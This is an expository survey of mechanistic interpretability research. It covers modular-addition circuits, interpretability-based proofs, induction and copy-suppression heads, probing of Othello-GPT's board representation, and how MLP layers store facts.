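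The fixed-attention network had six circles in its embeddings. Three of them alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the other three gave 16.7%, so a structure can be easy to see in the weights and still matter little to the output. Among other networks that solved the task, only 34% of one-layer transformers and about 6–12% of those with two to four layers met the criterion for circular embeddings. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The criterion was strict, so some that failed it may have had untidy circles.

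### One description or several

In two papers, overlapping groups argue that these networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The theorem does not help with a prime modulus such as 113, which has no smaller factors. In their account, each frequency instead narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several frequencies together leave only one.

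McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to lead comfortably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For addition modulo 113, their formula gives four randomly chosen frequencies at least an even chance of putting the right answer's summed cosines more than 0.4 above every other answer's. This is consistent with the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of up to four layers, usually without losing accuracy. But their description covers both Clock and Pizza partly because it does not specify how a network combines a and b. They also do not know why networks with trainable embeddings or extra layers learn only a few frequencies, while the simplest networks learn all of them.

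In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock does not arise in ordinary training. They downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons for every pair of numbers. If the standard transformer used the Clock, those inputs should form a circle for each frequency. Instead, the inputs in both networks formed the filled disc of the Pizza, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. The two designs were also closely similar across hundreds of newly trained networks.

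This is good evidence against the original account of how the standard transformer combines its inputs. It does not by itself explain why the two networks' logits depend so differently on a − b, because the disc describes what enters the MLP layer, and the layer could still process it differently in each network.

For a simpler network, one can derive the whole method from the weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and no attention, mainly with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23. Each neuron's incoming weights follow a cosine wave of one frequency, shifted by an angle φ, and its outgoing weights follow a wave of the same frequency, shifted by 2φ. Among neurons with the same frequency, the shifts are spread evenly around the circle.

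The doubled shift matters because of what happens when the neurons' contributions add up. The trained networks used ReLUs, but the algebra is simpler for neurons that square their input, which He and colleagues use in their theory. One neuron then contributes

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² · cos(wc + 2φ)

and the average over evenly spread values of φ is

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c))

Every term that still contains φ cancels out, leaving the Pizza formula with its first factor squared. This formula also predicts which wrong answers will score highest. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, adding up all three possible frequencies gives the right answer, 1, a score of 1.25. The answers to 3 + 3 and 5 + 5, which are 6 and 3, score 0.375, and all the others score −0.5. He and colleagues call this pattern a "flawed indicator function", since an ideal one would give the right answer a high score and all the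 wrong ones the same low score.

Researchers can describe most of the networks they have analysed closely in terms of waves and frequencies, but they still disagree about how a standard transformer combines its two inputs. Related structure appears in a much larger language model, Llama-3.1-8B. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues that this model reuses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. The mechanism consists of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

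### From a reading to a proof

The modulo-113 network can be checked by running it on all 12,769 input pairs. Most networks can't be tested on every input, so a reading of the weights would be more valuable if it could guarantee something about untested inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned such readings into proofs of performance for networks that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The team trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, and devised 102 proof strategies.

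Each strategy consists of a computation and a mathematical argument. The computation takes a network's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, the number is no higher than the network's accuracy over all possible inputs, each counted equally.

The weights suggest that the head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. In the matrix of attention scores between numbers, one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, and it depends almost entirely on the size of the number that the head attends to. Increasing that number by 1 multiplies its share of attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4.

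A proof based on this description must also account for everything the description leaves out. In the sequence 10, 9, 9, 9, for example, the 10 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 9s share the other 47%. With average values for the copying weights, the logit for 10 is roughly 1.5 higher than the logit for 9. But the direct path from the last number to the output also adds to each logit, and its entries have an average size of about 2.5. These entries hardly affect accuracy in practice, but a proof that used only their size would have to allow for the possibility that they favour 9, so it could not count this sequence as correct.

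Gross and colleagues treat all unexplained parts in this way, by assuming the values that would do the most harm. Shorter proofs rely more on such assumptions, so they usually guarantee less:

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
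| Also avoid checking every set of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from deviations | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because a network of this design that succeeds on certain simpler sequences must also succeed on the full one. The simpler sequences contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. This reduces the work by an amount that grows quickly with sequence length. There are about 10¹⁸ sequences of ten numbers, but the proof would still involve at most three different numbers at a time.

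The last two rows show the benefit of understanding the network better. If a part of the network barely varies with one of the numbers, a proof can calculate its average effect and assume the worst only about the small deviations from it. This doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation. The guarantees also tended to be better for networks whose attention scores more closely matched the single pattern in the explanation, so a tighter bound is some indication that the explanation is faithful.

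The method may be hard to extend to larger networks because worst-case errors multiply. When Gross and colleagues simplified the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the error in each was small. But they could not explain why these errors do not reinforce one another, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors do, which made its guarantee useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small. In a network with many layers, errors would have many more chances to accumulate.

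Software can also prove facts about a network without a human explanation of how it works, but no known method is fast in every case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input within given limits that produces an output within given limits. For example, we can check that a network never gives a dangerous output by asking whether any permitted input produces one. Anyone can check a proposed input with a single run of the network, but finding one, or showing that none exists, can be as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

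Their proof builds such puzzles into a network's weights. Suppose that q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, and that a puzzle requires at least one of them to be 1. The expression

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A network can compute one such y for each of n conditions and add them up. Its output can reach n only if some input satisfies all the conditions at once, so deciding whether the output can reach n amounts to solving the puzzle. The weights of this network are completely transparent, since each group of units has an obvious job, but the question about its behaviour can still be hard. NP-completeness means that no method can answer every such question in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is an open problem. It does not mean that the time required must grow exponentially.

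Particular networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues applied their program, Reluplex, to 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. Trying both states of every unit would have meant up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, but the program could avoid doing this for many units. It proved, among other things, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and nobody had to work out what any unit represents.

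## Attention heads that copy and match

In the networks that find the largest of four numbers, a single attention head attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. Many heads in language models copy words, and this is often visible in their weights. Elhage and colleagues worked out how to detect copying from the matrices of small transformers that have attention heads but no MLP layers.

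### Two tables for each head

In a one-layer model of this kind, a head reads only token embeddings. Let t_i be a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the token at position i, so that x_i = W_E t_i. If we leave out position and normalization, the attention score becomes

score(i, j) = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) t_j

The matrix in brackets is the query-key table. It has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and t_i and t_j pick out one entry, the score that the current token gives to an earlier one. Let A_ij be the share of attention that position i gives to position j after the softmax. Multiplying out the remaining matrices then gives the head's effect on the logits:

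change in logits at i = Σ_j A_ij (W_U W_O W_V W_E) t_j

The second bracketed matrix is the output-value table. Each column lists what the head would add to every logit if it attended only to that column's token.

The two tables together describe patterns of three tokens: an earlier token, the current token and a likely next one. Elhage and colleagues found, for example, that "Israel" followed later by "K" raises the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset". The tables can also reveal a head's mistakes. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the output-value table doesn't depend on the current token.

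With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Researchers can look up individual entries, but the whole table is too large to keep in mind, so they need ways to summarise it.

### Scoring a head for copying

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "Ann", "Bob" and "and", and a head with this output-value table:

| Token attended to | Change in logit of "Ann" | Change in logit of "Bob" | Change in logit of "and" |
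|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +4 | −1 | 0 |
| Bob | −1 | +4 | 0 |
| and | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The positive numbers on the diagonal mean that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. Suppose "and" gives either name a score of 3 and itself a score of 0 in the query-key table. In the text "Ann and", the head then gives "Ann" 95% of its attention. It raises the logit of "Ann" by 3.81 and lowers that of "Bob" by 0.95.

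Eigenvalues summarise the diagonal in a way that also covers groups of related tokens. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table merely multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. Here the table multiplies the contrast "Ann minus Bob" by 5, the sum "Ann plus Bob" by 3, and "and" by 1. The usual copying score is

(sum of the eigenvalues) / (sum of their absolute values)

which is 9/9 = 1 for this table. Reversing every sign would give −1, and a large random table would score close to 0, because its positive and negative eigenvalues roughly cancel. The calculation is quick even for a real vocabulary. A typical head passes everything through 64 dimensions, so at most 64 eigenvalues differ from zero, and one can obtain them from a 64-by-64 matrix.

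By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models copied to a significant degree, which agreed with what they saw in the tables. Researchers have since had a language model use this method to find copying heads. But a high score doesn't prove that a head copies every token. For example, attending to token A might change the logits of A and B by −1 and −2, while attending to B changes them by +3 and +4. The eigenvalues are then 1 and 2, which gives a perfect score of 1, even though attending to A lowers A's own logit.

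### Induction heads

A head that copies whatever name came earlier is a crude predictor. With two layers, a model can do better by checking what followed the current token last time. In the text "Ann Lee met Bob. Ann", it can predict "Lee" in three steps:

1. At "Lee", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds information about "Ann" to the residual stream.
2. At the second "Ann", a head in the second layer looks for positions whose previous token was "Ann", and so attends to "Lee".
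3. That second head copies "Lee" to the output.

Elhage and colleagues call the second head an induction head. It also works on sequences of random tokens, because it doesn't need to have learned that "Lee" often follows "Ann".

The mechanism predicts something about two products of weights. The output-value table of the induction head should copy. The other product passes through both heads:

W_Eᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K of the induction head) (W_O W_V of the earlier head) W_E

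Its entries give the score between the current token and the token before the source. If the head works by matching these two tokens, this table should also have positive eigenvalues. In a two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables. Elhage and colleagues chose these heads partly because the second product was unusually large, but a large product could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, so the test was not circular. They did have to run the model to learn from its attention patterns that the earlier head attends to the previous token. They also ran the model on a random sequence repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the positions predicted by the theory.

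To find such pairs, they divided the overall size of the product of two heads' matrices by the sizes of the separate matrices. A software error initially made the pattern look simpler than it was. The corrected figures showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

This composition score gives extra weight to the few directions in which the matrices are largest. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) instead measures how much the space one head writes to overlaps with the space another reads from. If the two spaces share exactly three of their 64 dimensions and are otherwise at right angles, the overlap is 3, however large the weights are. In a two-layer model, this measure picked out both pairs of a previous-token head and the strongest induction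 head, while the composition score was high for only one pair.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Earlier researchers had labelled the heads that it uses to complete sentences about two people. For example, the next word after "John and Mary went shopping, and Mary handed a drink to" should be "John". The new measure found labelled heads better than the composition score did (0.395 against 0.265, where 1 is perfect), and it also did better in two other small models. These figures are still low, and some known links between heads did not appear among the strongest overlaps. But the weights did lead to the discovery of a head in the fifth layer that seemed to read from and write to an unusually large number of others. Its attention patterns then showed that it mostly attends to its own position.

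One can test the dependence on previous-token heads by removing them. In Pythia 1B, a small open model, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight such heads reduced accuracy on repeated random sequences from 4.05% to zero, while removing a matched random set left it at 4.40%. The evidence from OLMoE, another open model, is weaker because random removals also reduced accuracy, from 4.8% to 1.3%, compared with 0.3% after removing the previous-token heads.

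*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes induction heads that copy whole concepts rather than one token at a time. These heads tend to attend to the last token of a multi-token word. The paper identified them by running models, and they would be hard to find in a table of single tokens.

### Reading what heads do across a model

An output-value table can contain relations other than copying. If attending to "France" raises "Paris" and attending to "Egypt" raises "Cairo", the head maps countries to capitals. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduced a method called MAPS for finding such relations. They collected word pairs for 20 relations and calculated, for every head in six language models, the share of pairs in which the second word was among the tokens that the first word raised most (the top ten for most relations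 and models). They counted a head as implementing a relation if this share reached 15%, so a head that qualifies may still be unreliable or do other things as well.

They then compared the scores with the heads' outputs on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.95 for copying names, 0.85 for giving a country's capital, and about 0.45 for matching works to locations. The correlation for giving a word's last letter was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could also attend to the rest of the prompt.

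Removing heads gave better evidence that the model uses them. Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero, up to 150 of them in Pythia 12B, and compared this with removing equally many random heads:

| Relation | Accuracy, intact model | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
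| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
| Copying names | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90% → 92% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% → 63% |
| Copying any token | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% → 88% |

For capitals, the heads found from the weights were clearly necessary for that task and not for the others. The heads for comparatives evidently do other things as well. The experiment removed heads in groups, so it doesn't show that every head in a group contributes.

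MAPS recovered the name-copying and capital heads that earlier researchers had found by running two GPT-2 models. It also found 25 more heads with similar tables in GPT-2 small and 46 more in GPT-2 medium. These additional heads may be active only in tasks that nobody had tested.

To find relations that a list chosen in advance would miss, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens that each head transforms most strongly, listed the five tokens whose scores each of them raises most, and asked the language model GPT-4o to look for a pattern. GPT-4o described one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, such as completing "inhib" to "inhibition" or going from "month" to "year". In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. The method worked less well in early layers, probably because heads there pass later layers information that does not correspond to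 output words.

### A head that suppresses copies

Some heads have an output-value table with a negative diagonal. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines one in GPT-2 small, head 7 of layer 10 (counting from 0). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict a second "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right answer, "war", more likely.

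For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head would lower most after attending to it. Exceptions included many function words, such as "of" and "the". By layer 10 the residual stream contains a developing prediction, so in the query-key table McDougall and colleagues replaced the current token's embedding with the unembedding vector of a predicted token. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest attention score for a prediction of the token was on an earlier occurrence of that token.

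These figures come from idealised inputs, so the team also checked them on web text. When the head attended substantially to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases. The most suppressed token was often a closely related one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that same token's logit, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output probabilities. The figure was 45% when they instead measured the size of the change in loss on each token.

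The 76.9% also depends on running the model to see which tokens it is predicting. When McDougall and colleagues calculated the head's attention from only the part of the residual stream that points along each token's unembedding vector, they recovered 25% of the effect. They recovered 61% when they also included related words and fitted a separate correction for every token. So something else in the stream also influences where the head attends, and they don't know what it represents.

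Copy suppression helps explain why ablation can mislead. When the team removed three heads that copy names, this head and a similar one had less to suppress, so they lowered the right answer's score less. That accounted for 39% of the later heads' compensation for the removed heads.

### Several jobs in one head

A single label for a head can hide most of what it does. One can split a head's query-key matrix further by singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple parts. Each part has a strength λ, a direction q for the current position and a direction k for the earlier one, and adds

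λ (q · x_i)(k · x_j)

to the attention score. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) argues that under some conditions these directions match the features a head responds to, so that a few large terms make up most of a score.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Llama 3.2-1B with one part for holidays and another for places. The holiday part makes a later "pumpkin" attend to "Halloween", and setting that part's strength to zero disrupted this attention. The labels are weaker evidence. A language model produced them by describing the texts on which each direction was active, and Cho and colleagues note that this procedure can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions.

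CLIP places images and text in a shared space, so directions in its weights can be labeled with phrases without collecting activations from images. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) split the output-value matrices of CLIP's image heads into directions and expressed each one as a combination of phrases. One direction combined "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". The method still runs CLIP's text encoder on the phrases, and Gentile and colleagues note that how much a direction contributes for a given image depends on the attention scores and the image's content.

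### Where a head will attend

How much attention a token gets depends on the query-key entries for all the tokens the head can attend to, because softmax makes the attention weights sum to one. If the earlier example becomes "Ann Bob and", each name gets about 49% of the attention, and the head raises the logit of "Ann" by 1.46 instead of 3.81. In "Ann Bob Ann and", the same weights raise the logit of "Ann" by 2.30 and that of "Bob" by 0.66, because "Ann" appears twice.

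Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for such effects in GPT-2 small. They first trained auxiliary networks to split its activations into features, then used the query-key and output-value matrices to derive rules linking the features. One kind of rule promotes "English" when a Canadian city is followed later by "speaks", and another suppresses "English" when that city is Montreal. In the first layer, more than a quarter of the features they studied had a suppressing rule of this kind. Such rules are easy to miss when looking only at texts where the feature is active. About 100 promoting rules were enough to describe most features well, but the fit was worse in later layers. Ranking rules by their effects on a small sample of text, instead of by the weights alone, caught more cases where a feature was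 active but also produced more false alarms.

Normalization is another complication, because most transformers divide each vector in the residual stream by a number that depends on the vector itself before a head reads it. Elhage and colleagues show that the rest of normalization can be merged into the weights, but this division can't. If the division halved the scores in "Ann and", the share of attention on "Ann" would drop from 95% to 82%. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) avoids the problem by converting its models into versions without normalization before analysing their weights.

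After the first layer, a head also reads what earlier layers have written, so the token embeddings alone may be a poor guide to its input. McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 small predicted text slightly better when they deleted the original embeddings from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer, so they used that layer's output in their tables. Elhage and colleagues' method of multiplying weight matrices together cannot be extended through an MLP layer in the same way, because the layer's units are nonlinear. MLP layers contain about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer.

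## A model trained on Othello moves

The weights of an MLP layer multiply a residual-stream vector, so we need to know what the directions in that vector represent before we can tell what a neuron responds to. Deep inside a model, researchers usually have to run the model to find out. The board game Othello is convenient for studying this because a player has to keep track of the board position, which anyone can calculate exactly from the moves.

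Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on a square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. It has a 512-dimensional residual stream and one token for each of the 60 playable squares. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and was never given the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained only on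 games that didn't open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of just 0.02%, so the model can't simply have memorised sequences. It still makes mistakes over a whole game. When Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, generated 1,000 games by sampling from its probabilities, 885 were legal throughout.

### A probe for each square

To find out whether the model tracks the board, one can train a linear probe for each square. The probe takes the activations x after some layer and calculates

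p = softmax(W x)

Here W has three rows, one for each possible state of the square, and each row is a direction in the residual stream. To train the probe, researchers run the model on recorded games, save x after each move and use an ordinary program to compute the true state of the board. They then adjust W, but not the model's own weights, until the probe gives the true states high probabilities, and test the probe on other games.

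Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. Their linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time in every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they got from an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of ReLU units reduced the error to 1.7%, so they concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy on 1,000 unseen games. They had 3.5 million games available for training, but the probes needed only about 100,000 samples.

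A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m·t is 1:

| To move | Disc is | m | t | m·t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | 1 | black |
| Black | yours | −1 | 1 | −1 | white |
| White | mine | 1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | 1 | black |

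A linear probe can only calculate a weighted sum, a·m + b·t + c. The scores for the two black cases add up to 2c, as do those for the two white cases, so the black scores can't both be positive while the white scores are both negative. A few ReLU units can do the multiplication, which is presumably how the nonlinear probe succeeded. "Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better, because in those terms the rule for legal moves is the same for both players.

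Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

The probes for different squares may share a structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaces the 192 separate directions with one vector per square, one vector per state and a map that combines them, an idea that goes back to Smolensky. This probe was 99% accurate with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate probes. Sharing structure accounts for only part of this saving, because choosing among three states takes only two directions per square, so separate probes could also be reduced to 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters.

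### What a high accuracy is worth

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it may have learned the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, they compared this with predicting parts of speech:

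| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task but far better at memorising, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is unlike real language, because it gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a different control, which shuffles whole sequences of labels among the inputs. When the task was to track whether a count is odd or even, probes trained on the shuffled labels stayed at about 50% accuracy, while those trained on the real labels reached almost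 100%.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how well one could predict the Othello board without the model, by training a baseline that uses who placed each disc but never flips any. The baseline labelled squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for the linear probe. The probe therefore did worse than a method that ignores the central rule of the game, even though its score seems to show some knowledge of the board. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%, so those probes do pick up the effect of flips.

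None of these controls shows that a model uses what a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by erasing information from BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the directions it used. For a direction w of length 1, this means replacing x with

x − (w · x) w

They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed equally many random directions. These are the results for BERT's final layer:

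| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Information about where a phrase starts is easy to decode, but erasing it did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use this information only in earlier layers. Part of speech clearly matters, and they conclude that grammatical relations do too. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker, because removing 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions at random did almost as much damage as erasing the information about those relations.

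Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used erasure to look for a second copy of the board. After they removed the probe directions for each square, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, even with a newly trained probe. They concluded that the model has only one linear representation of the board at that layer. But a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about 47% of the time, so the new probe was not the best one possible unless their score gives the three states equal weight.

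### Changing the represented board

If Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to choose moves, changing the representation should change the moves. Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed. They compared the model's top N predictions with the N moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both omitted legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a multiple of a linear probe direction to the residual stream.

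| Change | Method | Average errors without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | Gradient descent | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, giving a board no legal game can reach | Gradient descent | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Add a probe direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Add a probe direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row is particularly good evidence against memorisation, since no such board could have occurred in training. Activation patching could not easily have produced this result, because no legal game could supply the activations to copy. Both teams had to edit several layers. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, presumably using information from earlier moves that the edit had not changed.

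These experiments show that the represented board can control the predictions, but not that every prediction depends on it. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues could often read all the legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. Late in the game, most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be legal, so a simpler method may often be enough to predict legal moves. But editing the represented board after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the model combines several methods.

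### Reading neurons through the probes

Once we know what the directions mean, we can use them to interpret the weights. A neuron in an MLP layer has input weights w_in, a bias b and output weights w_out. Its activation on an input x is g(w_in · x + b), where g is the nonlinear function.

Suppose the directions for "C0 is empty", "D1 is yours" and "E2 is mine" are at right angles, and each has strength 1 in the stream when its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The three squares lie on a diagonal, so these facts make C0 a legal move. Let w_in be the sum of the three directions, let b be −2.5 and let g be the ReLU. The activation is then 0.5 when all three facts hold and 0 when any fails. w_in has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each of the three directions (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle), which reveals the squares that the neuron reads, even if none of the 512 numbers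 in w_in stands out. Comparing w_out with the probe directions and the unembedding vectors likewise shows what the neuron writes.

Singh and colleagues made this comparison for the input weights of Othello-GPT's neurons, using extra probes for squares that had just been played or flipped. They kept the similarities more than two standard deviations from the average. A neuron's activity can give a misleading impression of what it does, which its output weights can correct. Of the four neurons whose activity best matched "G2 was flipped", two wrote "G2 is yours" to the stream and the other two did something else.

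The same approach works for attention heads. Nanda and colleagues used the weights to calculate the vector that a first-layer head writes when it attends to a given move. The average cosine similarity between this vector and the "empty" direction for the same square was −0.862, so the heads mark a square as no longer empty by writing almost the opposite of "empty". This calculation doesn't involve following any particular game, but finding the "empty" direction required thousands of games.

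Researchers also have to decide in advance which properties to probe for. They can avoid this by getting a dictionary from a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to imitate an MLP layer using units that are rarely active.

Cosine similarities don't show how a neuron combines its inputs, so Singh and colleagues also fitted decision trees that predict each neuron's activation from the true board. Trees with at most four successive questions explained over 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (counting from 0). To test the rules in these trees, the team switched off the neurons associated with one pattern that makes a move legal. On the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, this lowered the move's logit by 1.85 when that pattern made it legal and by 0.68 when a different pattern did. The effect is fairly specific to the pattern, but the move usually remained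 among the top predictions, so other parts of the model must also raise its logit.

### One algorithm or many rules

A person would follow a game by updating the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves to do this, and Othello-GPT has only eight. If a late layer works out the board after move 20, only the layers after it can use the result at move 21.

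*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post, argues that the model instead combines many local rules. For example, if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, one circuit shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". When B4 or C4 is actually "mine", this is a mistake, which later layers correct. To explain how the model predicts moves, the post describes neurons that each detect a group of patterns that make a particular move legal. Those in layers 4 to 6 detected 75.2% of the 1,036 possible patterns with almost no misses or false alarms. But switching off such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average.

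The post does not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside these rules. One reader commented that an ordinary program for checking moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks if all the checks ran at once. If a short description could generate all the rules, it would be reasonable to call them one algorithm. One could look for such a description by expressing the neurons' weights in probe directions and checking whether neurons for the same pattern on different squares have matching weights.

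Local rules are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Singh and colleagues note that their decision trees do not cover the circuits identified in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next.

The answer may also depend on the training data. Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Vafa and others that the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games can predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. The version trained on random games does not have this problem.

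## Stored facts in language models

The words "The Eiffel Tower is in" don't imply "Paris" in the way that a list of Othello moves implies a position. A language model that completes the sentence correctly must have learned the answer in training, and its weights are all it keeps from training, so the fact must be in the weights in some form. Researchers disagree about whether it is stored in a particular place.

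### Reading the MLP weights

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, suggested looking in the MLP layers. Leaving out the biases, one can write such a layer as a sum over its units:

MLP(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

Here k_i, the unit's "key", is the vector of its incoming weights, and v_i, its "value", is the vector of its outgoing weights. (Attention has its own keys and values, which are unrelated.) The better the residual-stream vector x matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to the stream. Suppose one unit's value raises the logit of "Paris" by 2. If the stream at "Tower" matches the unit's key with a strength of 3, the unit directly adds 6 to that logit.

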